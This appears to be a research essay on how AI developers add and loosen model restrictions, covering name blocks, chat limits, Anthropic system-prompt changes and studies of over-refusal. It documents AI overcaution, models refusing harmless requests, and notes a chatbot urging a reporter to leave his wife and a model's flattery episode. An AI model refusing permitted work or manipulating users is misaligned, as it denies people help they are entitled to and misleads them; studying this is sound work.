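OpenAI's blocks on personal names seem to have a similar origin. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal. The law professor Jonathan Turley complained publicly that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write either name, or a handful of others. The block prevented false stories about the two men, but also true statements about them and about anyone who shared their names. OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged David Mayer, the name that attracted the most attention, and ChatGPT could write it again within days. The blocks on Hood's and Turley's names remained after that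 fix.

Google's restriction on election questions was mainly preventive. The company announced in December 2023 that it would limit which election questions its chatbot answered, and in March 2024 it confirmed that the limit applied wherever elections were due that year. A few weeks before the confirmation, an Indian minister had attacked the chatbot, by then called Gemini, over an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, but the policy predated that dispute. Gemini sent people to Google Search even for simple facts about candidates. In March 2025, after the main elections of 2024 and after several competitors had become more willing to discuss politics, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined some factual political questions.

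Microsoft acted much faster with its Bing chatbot. In February 2023, days after the launch, long conversations produced hostile or bizarre replies. In the best-known case, the chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter and urged him to leave his wife. On February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and users to 50 exchanges a day. The company said that most people found their answers within five exchanges, but the limit also cut off harmless conversations that needed more. Four days later Microsoft raised the limit to six exchanges per conversation, and by June it had reached 30.

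OpenAI added mental health restrictions to ChatGPT after the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. It announced parental controls and began routing conversations that showed signs of distress to models it considered more careful. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" over mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said new tools would let OpenAI safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

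Altman's promise is good evidence that OpenAI recognized the drawbacks of its restrictions, but weaker evidence that it removed them, because he didn't list them or say which ones would go. Repeating old questions about grief or medication might show that the answers had changed, but not why, because OpenAI can change the model, the routing and the instructions at different times.

### What the loosened restrictions had in common

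The table shows how soon each developer first loosened its restriction.

| Restriction | First loosening | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit on AI development | Announced 1 day after release | The restriction, now visible |
| Bing conversation limit | 4 days | A higher limit |
| ChatGPT name blocks | Days after publicity, for one name | Blocks on other names |
| Fable 5 biology filter | 59 days | Most research biology |
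| Fable 5 cybersecurity classifier of June 2026 | About 2 months | Exploit writing |
| ChatGPT mental-health restrictions | Promised about 7 weeks after the lawsuit | Not specified |
| Gemini election refusals | None by March 2025, after 15 months | Refusals of some factual questions |
| Google Photos labels | None by May 2023, after almost 8 years | The whole restriction |

Developers that loosened a restriction started early. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a developer keeps removing temporary fixes while its permanent rules accumulate. Slow loosening would not yet show up in the Fable 5 cases, though, because the model is only six months old.

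Developers loosened Bing's limits and the two Fable 5 filters the furthest, and in each case they could relax the rule without simply bringing back the original danger. Microsoft could raise Bing's limits by a few exchanges at a time and watch what happened. Anthropic could retrain a classifier to allow questions about symptoms while still blocking work on viruses. Google Photos had no such intermediate step, since even a much better image classifier might occasionally produce the same insulting label. Name blocks had none either, because OpenAI could replace one only with a model it trusted not to defame the person again.

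It also helped that the restriction hindered people who used the product heavily and could leave, whereas few people would cancel a subscription because an app can't find a gorilla. Programmers ran into the cybersecurity filter during paid work, and AI researchers had the expertise to understand the hidden safeguard and a large audience for their objections.

The biology filter fits this explanation less well. If complaints alone determined which restrictions were eased, professional biologists should have been among the first to benefit. Anthropic instead unblocked everyday health and school questions and kept the block on research, where it thought mistakes could be catastrophic. Severity of harm seems to explain this choice better than the number of complaints. Anthropic gave biologists a verification program, which let it respond to their complaints without opening the same capabilities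 to everyone.

The cases fit the prediction about breadth better. After a mistake with the label "gorilla", Google also removed the labels for monkeys and chimpanzees. Microsoft limited the length of all conversations because some long ones went wrong, and Anthropic's response to one bypass interrupted ordinary debugging. Altman described ChatGPT's mental health restrictions as similarly broad. But several of the broadest restrictions, including the original biology filter, didn't follow an incident. A developer that is unsure where the danger lies has reason to block widely whether or not an incident has occurred.

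### Why famous cases can't give a removal rate

These cases are well known because each involved something striking, such as an insult, a government order, a death or an apology. Reporters are unlikely to cover a restriction that blocks a few harmless questions about tenancy law, however long it lasts. Publicity can also hasten a restriction's removal, as it did with the name David Mayer, or make removal riskier for the developer, as with Google Photos. A removal rate based on famous cases could therefore be too high or too low, and these eight cases can't show which.

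Suppose a developer has 200 restrictions and the press writes about ten. If the developer removes eight of those ten and none of the others, case histories based on that coverage would suggest a removal rate of 80%, when the true rate is 4%. Case histories could also understate the rate if the developer regularly retires obscure restrictions during retraining without announcing it.

Almost every figure for Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to publicize falling block counts and a political reason to show that its safeguards were strong. Its admission that the June classifier made the product worse is more credible because it served neither purpose. For the older cases, the date of the last known change is often just the date when a journalist last checked.

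The cases still refute the strongest form of the accumulation claim, that developers never remove restrictions. Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws about two months after a restriction on similar work. To learn whether that is typical, a researcher would need a list of restrictions compiled without knowing how each one turned out.

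## Published instructions: which rules are added and which are dropped

Anthropic's published system prompts come close to such a list, because they contain obscure rules as well as famous ones. The company began publishing them in August 2024 with prompts for three models, each dated July 12, 2024 (Willison, *Anthropic Release Notes*, 2024). In April 2026 it was still the only major AI lab to do so, according to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). The record therefore shows how one company edits its rules, and its competitors may edit theirs differently.

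Anthropic publishes each model's prompts on a separate page, and they run to thousands of words, so changes are hard to spot by eye. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a version history that makes comparison easy using Git, software that programmers use to record changes to files. Willison copies each prompt into Git and back-dates the entry to the day Anthropic published it, so anyone can pick two versions and see the added and deleted words marked. A daily automated job collects new prompts and has an OpenAI model summarize the differences, because Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarize its own instructions.

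### Length and number of rules

Claude's system prompts grew about tenfold in two years, then shrank slightly. *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, by the programmer Flavio Copes, gives rough word counts for nine of them. Claude Opus 3's prompt had about 350 words in July 2024, Opus 4.7's had 3,678 in April 2026, and Opus 5's had 3,227 in July 2026. The longest prompt in his table, from November 2024, has 4,112 words, but it contains two similar sets of instructions, one for text chats and one for chats with images.

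Anthropic's system prompts started growing again in September. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is about 28,200 characters long, 26% longer than *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026). The page titles are in German and Russian, but the prompts are in English. New copyright rules and two worked examples take up roughly 4,000 characters, about two-thirds of the increase.

The length of the instructions is a poor guide to the number of restrictions in them. In April 2026 Anthropic used 61 words to tell Opus 4.7 not to give confident legal or financial advice, and in October it used 39 words for the same rule.

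The table below therefore compares the rules themselves. It leaves out rewordings, product information and most rules about style. The first row relies on a 2025 comparison by Drew Breunig, who writes about system prompts, and the second on Willison's notes. Both writers covered only highlights and may have missed small changes. The other rows compare the safety rules in Anthropic's own texts, including three dated versions in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026).

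| Comparison | Main restrictions added | Restrictions dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, May 2025 | Malicious code | None reported |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, April 2026 | A larger child-safety section; exact diet and exercise advice for people with signs of an eating disorder; one-word answers on contested subjects | None reported |
| Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, June 2026 | Three child-safety rules; guidance on using illegal drugs; diagnoses the user hasn't mentioned | One child-safety rule |
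| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Lyrics, poems and passages from books; known characters, artworks and logos; agreeing that self-harm helps | None |
| Opus 4.7, April to October 2026 | More detailed limits on conventional weapons; doses of children's medicines | None |

Anthropic added about a dozen restrictions in these comparisons and dropped one. The exact total depends on how finely one divides the rules, but additions outnumber removals on any reasonable count. The dropped rule barred Claude from giving photo-editing or styling advice to minors who had shown an intention to sexualize themselves. Other child-safety rules still cover many of the same cases, so dropping it may have changed little.

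The refusal and wellbeing sections of Opus 4.7's April prompt contained about 15 restrictions, and all but one were still in the Fable 5.1 prompt in September. A loss of about 7% in four and a half months is closer to the slow-removal rows of the model presented earlier than to its 50% row, although a few months is a short time to judge a removal rate.

The last row is especially informative because it follows a single model after its release, so a deleted line would be unlikely to mean that Anthropic had trained the behavior into a newer model. Between April and October, Anthropic shortened many of its rules, which meant going through the text line by line, but it kept every restriction.

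Some of the added rules are narrow. The rule on children's medicines applies only when the user says the medicine is for a child, and it exempts healthcare professionals. Claude may still report the dose on the product's label, but it must not give a dose from memory if it can't find the label. The rule is much narrower than the blanket requirements that construction firms tend to adopt after accidents.

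The drug paragraph in the Fable 5.1 prompt is a reworded version of an earlier instruction, although Willison described it as new. In June, Anthropic told Fable 5 to "generally" decline to give guidance on doses, timing and combinations of illegal drugs, even for harm reduction. The September version leaves out "generally" and adds the production and distribution of drugs to the list, but it also names three harm-reduction websites that Claude can send people to. Claude should now warn about dangerous interactions and decline to advise on combinations, so a question about whether two drugs are safe together falls under both instructions.

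A count of rules also misses the most permissive line in the published prompts. In the prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic told Claude to help by default and to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". One such instruction could prevent more over-refusal than deleting several narrow rules. The later Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't contain the line, but the October prompt for Opus 4.7, published after both, does.

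### Temporary fixes

Anthropic removes other kinds of instruction readily. The Claude 3.7 prompt, quoted by Willison (2025), included several that corrected well-known faults. It told Claude to number each letter before saying how many a word contained, to restate every condition of a classic puzzle in case the user had altered it, and to avoid hackneyed images in poems. Breunig found that all of these temporary fixes were gone from the Claude 4 prompt. He asked the new model how many Rs are in "strawberry", a question earlier models were known for getting wrong, and it answered correctly. He inferred that Anthropic had trained the faults away. His test supports that for counting letters, but not for puzzles or poetry.

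Claude 4's prompt included a new instruction never to open a reply by praising the question. Breunig thought Anthropic added it when it was too late to retrain Claude 4, in response to the flattery episode with GPT-4o a month earlier. By April 2026, the published prompt for Opus 4.7 no longer contained the instruction.

A dropped instruction can also return. Anthropic used to tell Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". With Opus 4.7, it dropped that instruction and a rule against emotes (actions written between asterisks). Willison presumed that the new model no longer had these habits. The instruction about "honestly" returned in Fable 5.1, this time with a reason. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, suggests that the habit was hard to train out or was reported too late.

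Some safety rules seem to have started as temporary fixes too. In its assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors and had room for improvement on child safety. It had largely dealt with both problems by updating the system prompt. Anthropic made these additions after its own tests, as it had with Fable 5's first cybersecurity filter. They appear to work, since Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the prompt's safety instructions than without them.

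Anthropic could remove such rules once a later model behaved well without them, as it did with the rule about counting letters, but the published record so far shows almost none of them being removed. The blame argument would predict this difference, because an employee would be blamed more if deleting a rule about self-harm led to a death than if deleting a rule about poetry led to a few bad poems. But caution about the harm itself would produce the same pattern.

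The programming tool Claude Code shows a similar split. Anthropic doesn't publish its prompt, but users can see parts of it while the program runs. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the versions before and after September 2025, when the prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169. Anthropic softened or deleted instructions about brevity, comments and coding style. It also added a list of prohibitions on Git commands that can destroy a programmer's work. These prohibitions seemed to the writer to be responses to real incidents.

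Anthropic later went much further. According to Copes, it found that instructions in the Claude Code prompt conflicted with each other, removed more than 80% of the text and saw no clear drop in its coding test results. Breunig reports that Anthropic also advises customers to greatly simplify, or even remove, the task instructions they wrote for older models. One reviewer, Mike Taylor, got terrible results when he used his slide-making instructions with Fable 5, and the slides improved after he deleted a large part of the instructions. Breunig's explanation is that newer models follow instructions more closely, so an instruction that had a slight influence on older models now constrains newer ones. If he is right, an old safety rule could cause more over-refusal in a new model even if its wording stayed the same. However, the 80% cut doesn't show that safety rules could be cut as deeply,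 because coding tests wouldn't detect the harm those rules prevent.

Anthropic also dropped some rules about emotional dependence from the prompt for Fable 5.1. It had told Fable 5 never to thank people merely for reaching out and never to encourage them to keep talking. These rules were not yet in the April prompt for Opus 4.7 and were gone by September, so they were probably in use for less than five months. Breunig offers a charitable explanation, that the rules made Claude end conversations abruptly, and a less charitable one, that they reduced use of the product. Anthropic kept a related rule that Claude must not ask people to stay when they want to leave. Dropping the others reduced the number of rules but is unlikely to affect over-refusal, because they limited how Claude behaved in a conversation rather than what people could ask it.

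### The copyright rules

Under the lyrics rule in Fable 5.1, Claude doesn't reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part. After refusing once, it keeps refusing reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. The rule also covers lines users paste in and describe as their own song. If Claude mistakes a songwriter's own chorus for someone else's, the songwriter can't easily get it to reverse the refusal.

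A companion rule bars Claude from drawing known characters, even in a new pose or style, and this includes drawings it makes by writing code. In Anthropic's example, a parent wants a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog running very fast. Claude recognizes Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison tried the same request and got almost exactly that reply. Whether this is over-refusal depends on whose risk counts. One banner at a child's party costs Sonic's owner almost nothing, but a company whose product could draw millions of Sonics faces a legal risk that the parent doesn't share.

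Willison doubts that the timing of the lyrics rule was a coincidence. The rule appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training its models on databases of song lyrics. This is his inference, and other dates make it less certain. In March, the music publisher BMG had already accused Anthropic of pirating its songs to train Claude (*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026), but the prompts that Anthropic published in April and June still had no lyrics rule. Opus 4.7 had none even in November, although people use it through the same apps as Fable. The lawsuits also concern what Anthropic copied for training, whereas the rule limits what Claude writes.

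Willison's *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* was already discussing instructions on copyrighted content in May 2025, so the rule may have forerunners in text that Anthropic doesn't publish. For drawings, Willison suggests a different cause, that Fable may have become good enough at drawing with code for copying to matter. The lawsuits may well have hastened the lyrics rule, but it is a weaker example of a restriction following an incident than it first appears.

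The lyrics rule makes an exception for songs and poems first published before 1929. US copyright in works from that period lasts for 95 years after publication and runs to the end of the calendar year. A work published in year Y therefore enters the public domain on January 1 of year Y + 96:

- 1928 + 96 = 2024
- 1930 + 96 = 2026

The cutoff in the prompt would have been correct in 2024. By September 2026 it was two years out of date, so Claude was supposed to refuse songs and poems from 1929 and 1930 that Americans were free to copy. Unless Anthropic edits the line, the gap will grow to three years on January 1, 2027, and by another year each January after that, without anyone deciding to make the restriction stricter.

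Anthropic may have wanted a safety margin, because Claude can misremember when a poem was published and many other countries count copyright from the author's death. But a deliberate margin would normally stay the same size, and this one grows. Anthropic could easily fix the problem by allowing works published at least 96 calendar years ago, since the same prompt already supplies the current date. The rule on drawings avoids the problem by permitting public-domain works without naming a year.

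A separate copyright filter may have gone out of date in the same way. The AI Downside's *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026), a round-up of user complaints, describes someone who tried to convert a book of poetry to text and got an error message. According to smitop, a commenter on Hacker News, the error appears only when a filter detects that Claude is producing copyrighted text, and the book had entered the US public domain on January 1, 2026. The commenter added that Anthropic "probably" doesn't remove works from the filter when their copyright expires. The round-up presents the outdated filter as the established cause, although smitop was guessing.

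Another possible explanation is that the filter reacts to any close match with an existing text, whatever its legal status. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* describes the filter's purpose as preventing Claude from replicating existing material, and accepts that it sometimes stops people who weren't trying to copy anything. In *Tell HN*, a programmer, freedomben, reports getting the same error on three projects after asking Claude to add the AGPLv3, a standard open-source license that anyone may copy word for word. If so, removing expired copyrights from a list would not unblock the poetry book. Someone could test the two explanations by requesting poems from the 1920s and from 1930. If the filter stopped only the later ones, smitop's guess would look much more plausible.

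Correcting the date in the prompt might not be enough either, because the filter could still block a poem from 1930.

### What the published prompts leave out

Anthropic publishes one version of each current model's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with search on, use unpublished versions. The unpublished text can be much longer than the published text. Breunig put the full Claude 4 prompt, including instructions for web search and for creating documents, at about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The published Opus 4 prompt had about 1,700 words, or very roughly 2,300 tokens, about a tenth of the full prompt.

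A rule can therefore still apply after Anthropic removes it from the published prompt. Anthropic told Fable 5 that it could end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, but the Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention this. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, its answer described a similar procedure and attributed it to a block of instructions outside the published prompt. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but this answer is consistent with what Anthropic acknowledges about unpublished versions.

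Instructions may also take effect before Anthropic publishes them. elvec1o's unofficial copy of a prompt, in *Claude Opus 4.7*, marks the instruction to help by default as new on April 17, 2026. Anthropic's page for that model doesn't show the instruction until October 30. If the copy is authentic, the more permissive rule applied to some users about six months before it appeared on Anthropic's page.

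Restrictions can also move from the prompt to a filter. In April, Anthropic told Opus 4.7 to take extra care with explosives and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The corresponding line for Fable 5 covered only explosives. Fable 5 also launched with a filter that blocked almost all of biology, so the shorter line doesn't necessarily mean that the restrictions were loosened.

The product descriptions in the prompts sometimes suggest changes to these filters. In October the Opus 4.7 prompt described Fable 5.1 as having additional safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and research on language models. In November it described Fable 5.2 as having them only for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic may have dropped the restriction on AI development that caused so much protest in June, or only shortened the description.

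The prompts also don't record what Anthropic changed in its training data, so the count in the table is evidence only of how Anthropic edits one document. It can't show that Claude as a whole has accumulated restrictions at the same rate.

### Statements of intent

Anthropic has published one document that it uses in training, a 2026 constitution describing the values and character it wants Claude to have. According to Willison, it is more than 35,000 tokens long. An earlier version leaked when a user got Claude to recite it, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on it. In the constitution, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, and it gives reasons for most of what it asks.

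The prompts follow this approach only in part. The instruction to help by default lets Claude judge what counts as a serious risk, but the ban on drawing known characters leaves it almost no discretion, even for a child's birthday banner. The constitution does allow firm rules where mistakes would be very serious, and a company facing several copyright lawsuits may see its legal exposure that way. Still, someone who had read only the constitution would not have predicted the hedgehog example.

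OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI first released it in 2024 and has revised it several times, keeping a dated change log that shows when it added, dropped or reworded a principle. Deleting a principle from the Model Spec is more likely to reflect a change in what the developer wants than deleting a line from a system prompt.

But the Model Spec describes intended behavior, and a model's actual behavior can differ. OpenAI could remove a restriction that its models still follow because of their training, or keep a principle that they often don't follow. OpenAI also doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompt, so outsiders can't compare it with the company's stated principles, as they can for Claude.

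## Controlled comparisons: what one more restriction does to harmless requests

The most direct way to measure how many harmless requests a restriction blocks is to send the same requests to the same model with and without the restriction. Few published comparisons isolate a single rule, but several come close.

### With and without the system prompt

Anthropic ran a test of this kind for its Claude Opus 5 system card, published in July 2026. The test used a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones on sensitive subjects, both covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. Each model answered them first with no system prompt and then with the Claude app's system prompt. Anthropic left its real-time filters out of the test, so every refusal came from the model itself.

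| Model | Harmless prompts refused, without → with system prompt | Harmful prompts answered safely, without → with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% → 0.47% | 96.34% → 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% → 0.49% | 96.94% → 98.51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% → 1.54% | 96.65% → 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% → 0.55% | 97.46% → 98.79% |

All four models refused more harmless prompts with the system prompt than without it. Even the smallest increase, for Opus 4.8, is well outside the margins of error. All four also gave fewer harmful answers.

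For Opus 5, the system prompt raised refusals by 380 per 100,000 harmless prompts, from 90 to 470, and cut harmful answers by 2,200 per 100,000 harmful prompts, from 3,660 to 1,460. Harmful requests may be rare in real use, so the extra refusals could still outnumber the prevented harmful answers. If 1% of 100,000 sensitive requests were harmful, the system prompt would prevent 22 harmful answers and cause about 376 extra refusals. The two numbers would be equal only if about 15% of the requests were harmful. Whether preventing one harmful answer is worth 17 extra refusals depends on how much harm the answer would do. Without the system prompt, Opus 5 sometimes gave personal numeric targets to people in conversations about disordered eating, which could do far more damage than a few unnecessary refusals.

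These figures are for the whole system prompt, including the instruction to help by default, which should reduce refusals. The increase of 0.38 percentage points is therefore a net effect. Dividing it by the number of restrictions wouldn't give the effect of each, because one rule could account for nearly all of the increase.

Anthropic's two sets of figures also differ in their use of thinking, a mode in which Opus 5 can reason at length before it answers. The figures without the system prompt combine results with thinking on and off, while the figures for the app come only from results with thinking on. Some of the change could come from the extra reasoning.

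Testing only single messages would have missed the benefit of the system prompt's child-safety instructions. Opus 5 answered every harmful single message on this subject safely, with or without the prompt. But in long conversations where a simulated user gradually pushed the model toward harm, the share it handled appropriately rose from 86% without the prompt to 99% with it. Refusals of harmless single messages about child safety went from 0.15% to 0.19%, a change within the margin of error. Anthropic's tables don't give a separate refusal rate for long harmless conversations, so the prompt's effect on refusals there is unknown.

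The AI company xAI made a change in the other direction when it revised grok-4-fast's system prompt to reduce refusals. SpeechMap, a project that tracks whether models will help with controversial speech, had given the model an unusually low score, and xAI asked for a retest after the change. The score rose from 77.5% to 94.1% for the version that reasons before answering and from 77.9% to 97.9% for the version that doesn't. The share of requests that the model didn't fully help with therefore fell by about three-quarters in the first version and nine-tenths in the second.

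Editing the system prompt was enough to remove most of grok-4-fast's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as less influential than changes in post-training, but that remark was about flattery. SpeechMap didn't report what xAI changed. The company may have deleted a restriction, or kept them all and added an instruction to be more helpful. SpeechMap's scores also don't cover dangerous requests, so they don't show whether the new prompt let more of those through.

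### More caution or better judgment

Like the filters compared earlier, a model with a new system prompt can become more accurate or merely stricter. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two using signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. It uses two quantities:

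d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means it refuses both kinds more readily.

The study tested 13 models on the same requests under prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Every model had a lower c when the prompt emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied by model.

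They also varied how fully each prompt spelled out its rule. A vague prompt named a priority, an explicit one stated when it applied, and the fullest version added what to do in doubtful cases, such as refusing by default. Fuller prompts made the models more cautious but not noticeably more accurate. Average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363 across the three versions, while d′ hardly moved. For a model with a d′ of 2.36, the average under vague prompts, going from the vague version to the fullest would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 75% to 79% and of harmless ones from 4.6% to 6.1%.

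The evidence is strongest for the ten open models, which received 850 requests under each prompt. The three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30. Each prompt also contained only one priority, unlike the long prompts companies use.

Anthropic's figures fit the same pattern, although the calculation is rough because Anthropic counts redirections as well as refusals as safe answers. With the system prompt, c fell for all four Claude models, but d′ rose slightly for two and fell for the other two, including Opus 5, where it went from about 4.9 to 4.8. Youden's J still improved for all four, rising from 96.3 to 98.1 percentage points for Opus 5. Without the system prompt, the models made far more errors on harmful requests than on harmless ones, so extra caution corrected more errors than it caused. A rising J therefore doesn't prove that a model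 has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Extra caution can increase refusals of harmless requests much more in other models. *PsychoSafe* (2026) added a safety prompt to an open model and tested it on XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are dangerous. Correct refusals rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, but refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 13.2% to 24.0%. A version fine-tuned on the desired behavior refused only 3.6% to 9.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the system prompt, but the fine-tuning improved safety outside its intended subject less than the safety prompt did.

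### Adding a single line

*Enmo Safety* (2026) comes closer to testing individual rules. It describes an automated system in which one model proposed changes to the safeguards around Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system kept only those that passed a test. After seven rounds it had accepted two changes, both new sentences in the prompt meant to reduce over-refusal. The first told Haiku not to refuse a request on general grounds of legality or terms of service if it fell outside the listed categories of harm. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 33.3% to 26.7%, and unsafe behavior stayed at 1.1%. The second told Haiku to treat the tools and accounts it had been given as available in a test environment. It removed the remaining unsafe behavior but left the refusal rate unchanged.

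A longer prompt can therefore cause fewer refusals, but the test was small. The 1.1% unsafe rate was one answer out of 90. The system at first rejected the helpful sentence because a technical error had removed one test item, and 1 in 89 is a slightly higher rate than 1 in 90.

A sentence that isn't a restriction can also make models refuse more harmless requests. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. They put a sentence such as "I am a defense lawyer" before harmless requests from OR-Bench. Refusals rose significantly in three of the models. In two of those three, claiming to be a lawyer or a court's legal counsel caused more refusals than telling the model to ignore its restrictions. The fourth model, Qwen 3, almost never refused with or without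 the added sentence.

The effect also appeared with real documents, when the researchers asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1's refusals of the English versions rose from 18.8% to 69.0% when the request included a sentence attributing it to a supreme court's legal counsel. Gemma 4, which had reacted to the same sentence in the OR-Bench test, refused almost none of the paragraphs.

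Anyone testing a new restriction needs a third version of the prompt, in which a neutral sentence of similar length replaces the rule. Without it, they could blame the restriction for refusals that any mention of crime or courts would have caused.

### How training spreads a refusal

Researchers study trained restrictions by comparing copies of a model with and without safety training. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues introduced an influential method that mixed harmful prompts and safe refusals into ordinary training data. According to Lu and colleagues, making refusals about 5% of the examples was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts, typically with no loss of general ability.

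When Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe, the effect extended beyond harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For part of the training, their smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms. An answer was still more likely, but a small change in wording could have led to a refusal.

*UpSafe°C* (2025) provides a similar before-and-after comparison. Ordinary safety fine-tuning raised full refusals from 26.2% to 39.9% on the hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench. On another set, the rate rose from 2.9% to 12.2%, a smaller increase in percentage points, but one that made refusals about four times as common.

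Part of the explanation is that certain words trigger refusals. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 340 harmless prompts and marked the words in each that might cause a refusal. Qwen2-VL, an image-and-text model, refused 40% of the prompts about violent-sounding actions on objects, such as strangling a tangle of Christmas lights. An alarming word doesn't always cause a refusal, though. None of the four models they tested refused to define things like the chemical composition of sarin gas. Some refusals seem to come from a broader pattern in the request. DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 64% of requests for the private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number, apparently applying protections for real people's data to fictional people.

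Xue and colleagues looked for this spread inside a model. Their examples of triggers were the cleaned-up requests described earlier, which kept the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. They compared the model's internal activity on these triggers with its activity on everyday test questions. The activity was more similar for questions the model refused than for questions it answered. This is a correlation, but it fits their finding that refusals became rarer as they reworded the triggers to be less like the original harmful prompts.

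Their remedy, as described earlier, was to train the model to answer harmless requests built from the triggers, which worked better than a much larger set of generic examples. They also tested how close the resemblance had to be:

| Harmless examples used in training | Harmless everyday questions refused | Harmful prompts that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up versions of the harmful prompts | 21% | 8.0% |
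| Looser rewordings | 55% | 3.5% |
| Vaguest rewordings | 60% | 4.2% |

If this holds for larger models, a developer can't offset the over-refusal caused by a new restriction with a general stock of harmless examples. It has to write harmless examples that match each restriction, and it may have to accept that a somewhat larger share of harmful prompts gets through. A developer in a hurry after an incident could easily collect the harmful examples and skip the matching harmless ones.

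The training method matters too. Xue and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. With generic harmless examples, refusals of everyday questions rose only from 5.0% to 6.7%, so a developer checking ordinary use would have seen little wrong, but refusals of the hardest OR-Bench prompts rose from 17% to 98%. Examples built from the triggers lowered the latter to 57%, still more than three times the original rate.

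Lu and colleagues tried to prevent refusals from spreading to harmless requests by adding a stage, called contrastive refinement, before safety training. They showed the model 250 prompts that only sound harmful and 500 that are harmful, and adjusted its middle layers so that its internal representations of the two groups moved apart. They left the safety training itself unchanged. The extra stage raised the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that Llama 3 answered from 59% to 85%, while its safety score fell from 93% to 91%. For a medium-sized Qwen model, the share answered rose from 34% to 71% and the safety score fell by one point.

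The extra stage worked better than adding the same 250 prompts to the safety training, which raised the Qwen model's share only to 53% and didn't change Llama's. However, the extra stage also lowered Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions from 56% to 51%. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that training in a restriction unavoidably causes over-refusal, since the same safety examples caused much less of it in a model that had first learned the distinction.

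### Many instructions at once

These experiments add only one block of safety training or one prompt, but a model in a product has to follow dozens of instructions at once. Researchers have mostly studied that situation with instructions about style and format.

In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on characters per line in 99% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 in 97%, when that was the only instruction. With five other instructions added, those rates fell to 20% and 2%. Kutomanov's survey of this research, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), describes IFScale, a test that asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best models included only 68% of the words when there were 500. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their format and position. According to Kutomanov, by 80 rules almost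 every answer from each of the five models tested broke at least one.

That last result sounds worse than it is. If a model followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, the share of answers that obeyed all 80 would be:

0.95^80 ≈ 0.017

Fewer than 2% of answers would be perfect even though the model was still following nearly every rule.

These findings could point to more refusals or fewer. If a crowded prompt makes a model follow its instructions less reliably, it might miss some restrictions and refuse less. But Kutomanov also cites work by Mittal in which models had to follow format instructions while doing a second, harder task. Compliance with requirements for the end of an answer fell by up to half, while compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. A model with a long safety prompt might therefore still apply the prohibitions but miss the exceptions. For example, a model that applied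 Claude's rule on children's medicines but missed the exemption for healthcare professionals would refuse a nurse.

None of these experiments measured refusals, so this is only a hypothesis. Many of the models are also old, and newer ones can probably follow more instructions at once. Kutomanov's estimate of about 37 rules comes from testing GPT-4o mini on swapping words in meaningless text. A useful follow-up would keep one restriction and its exception fixed, add unrelated instructions around them, and count how often the model refuses people the exception should protect.

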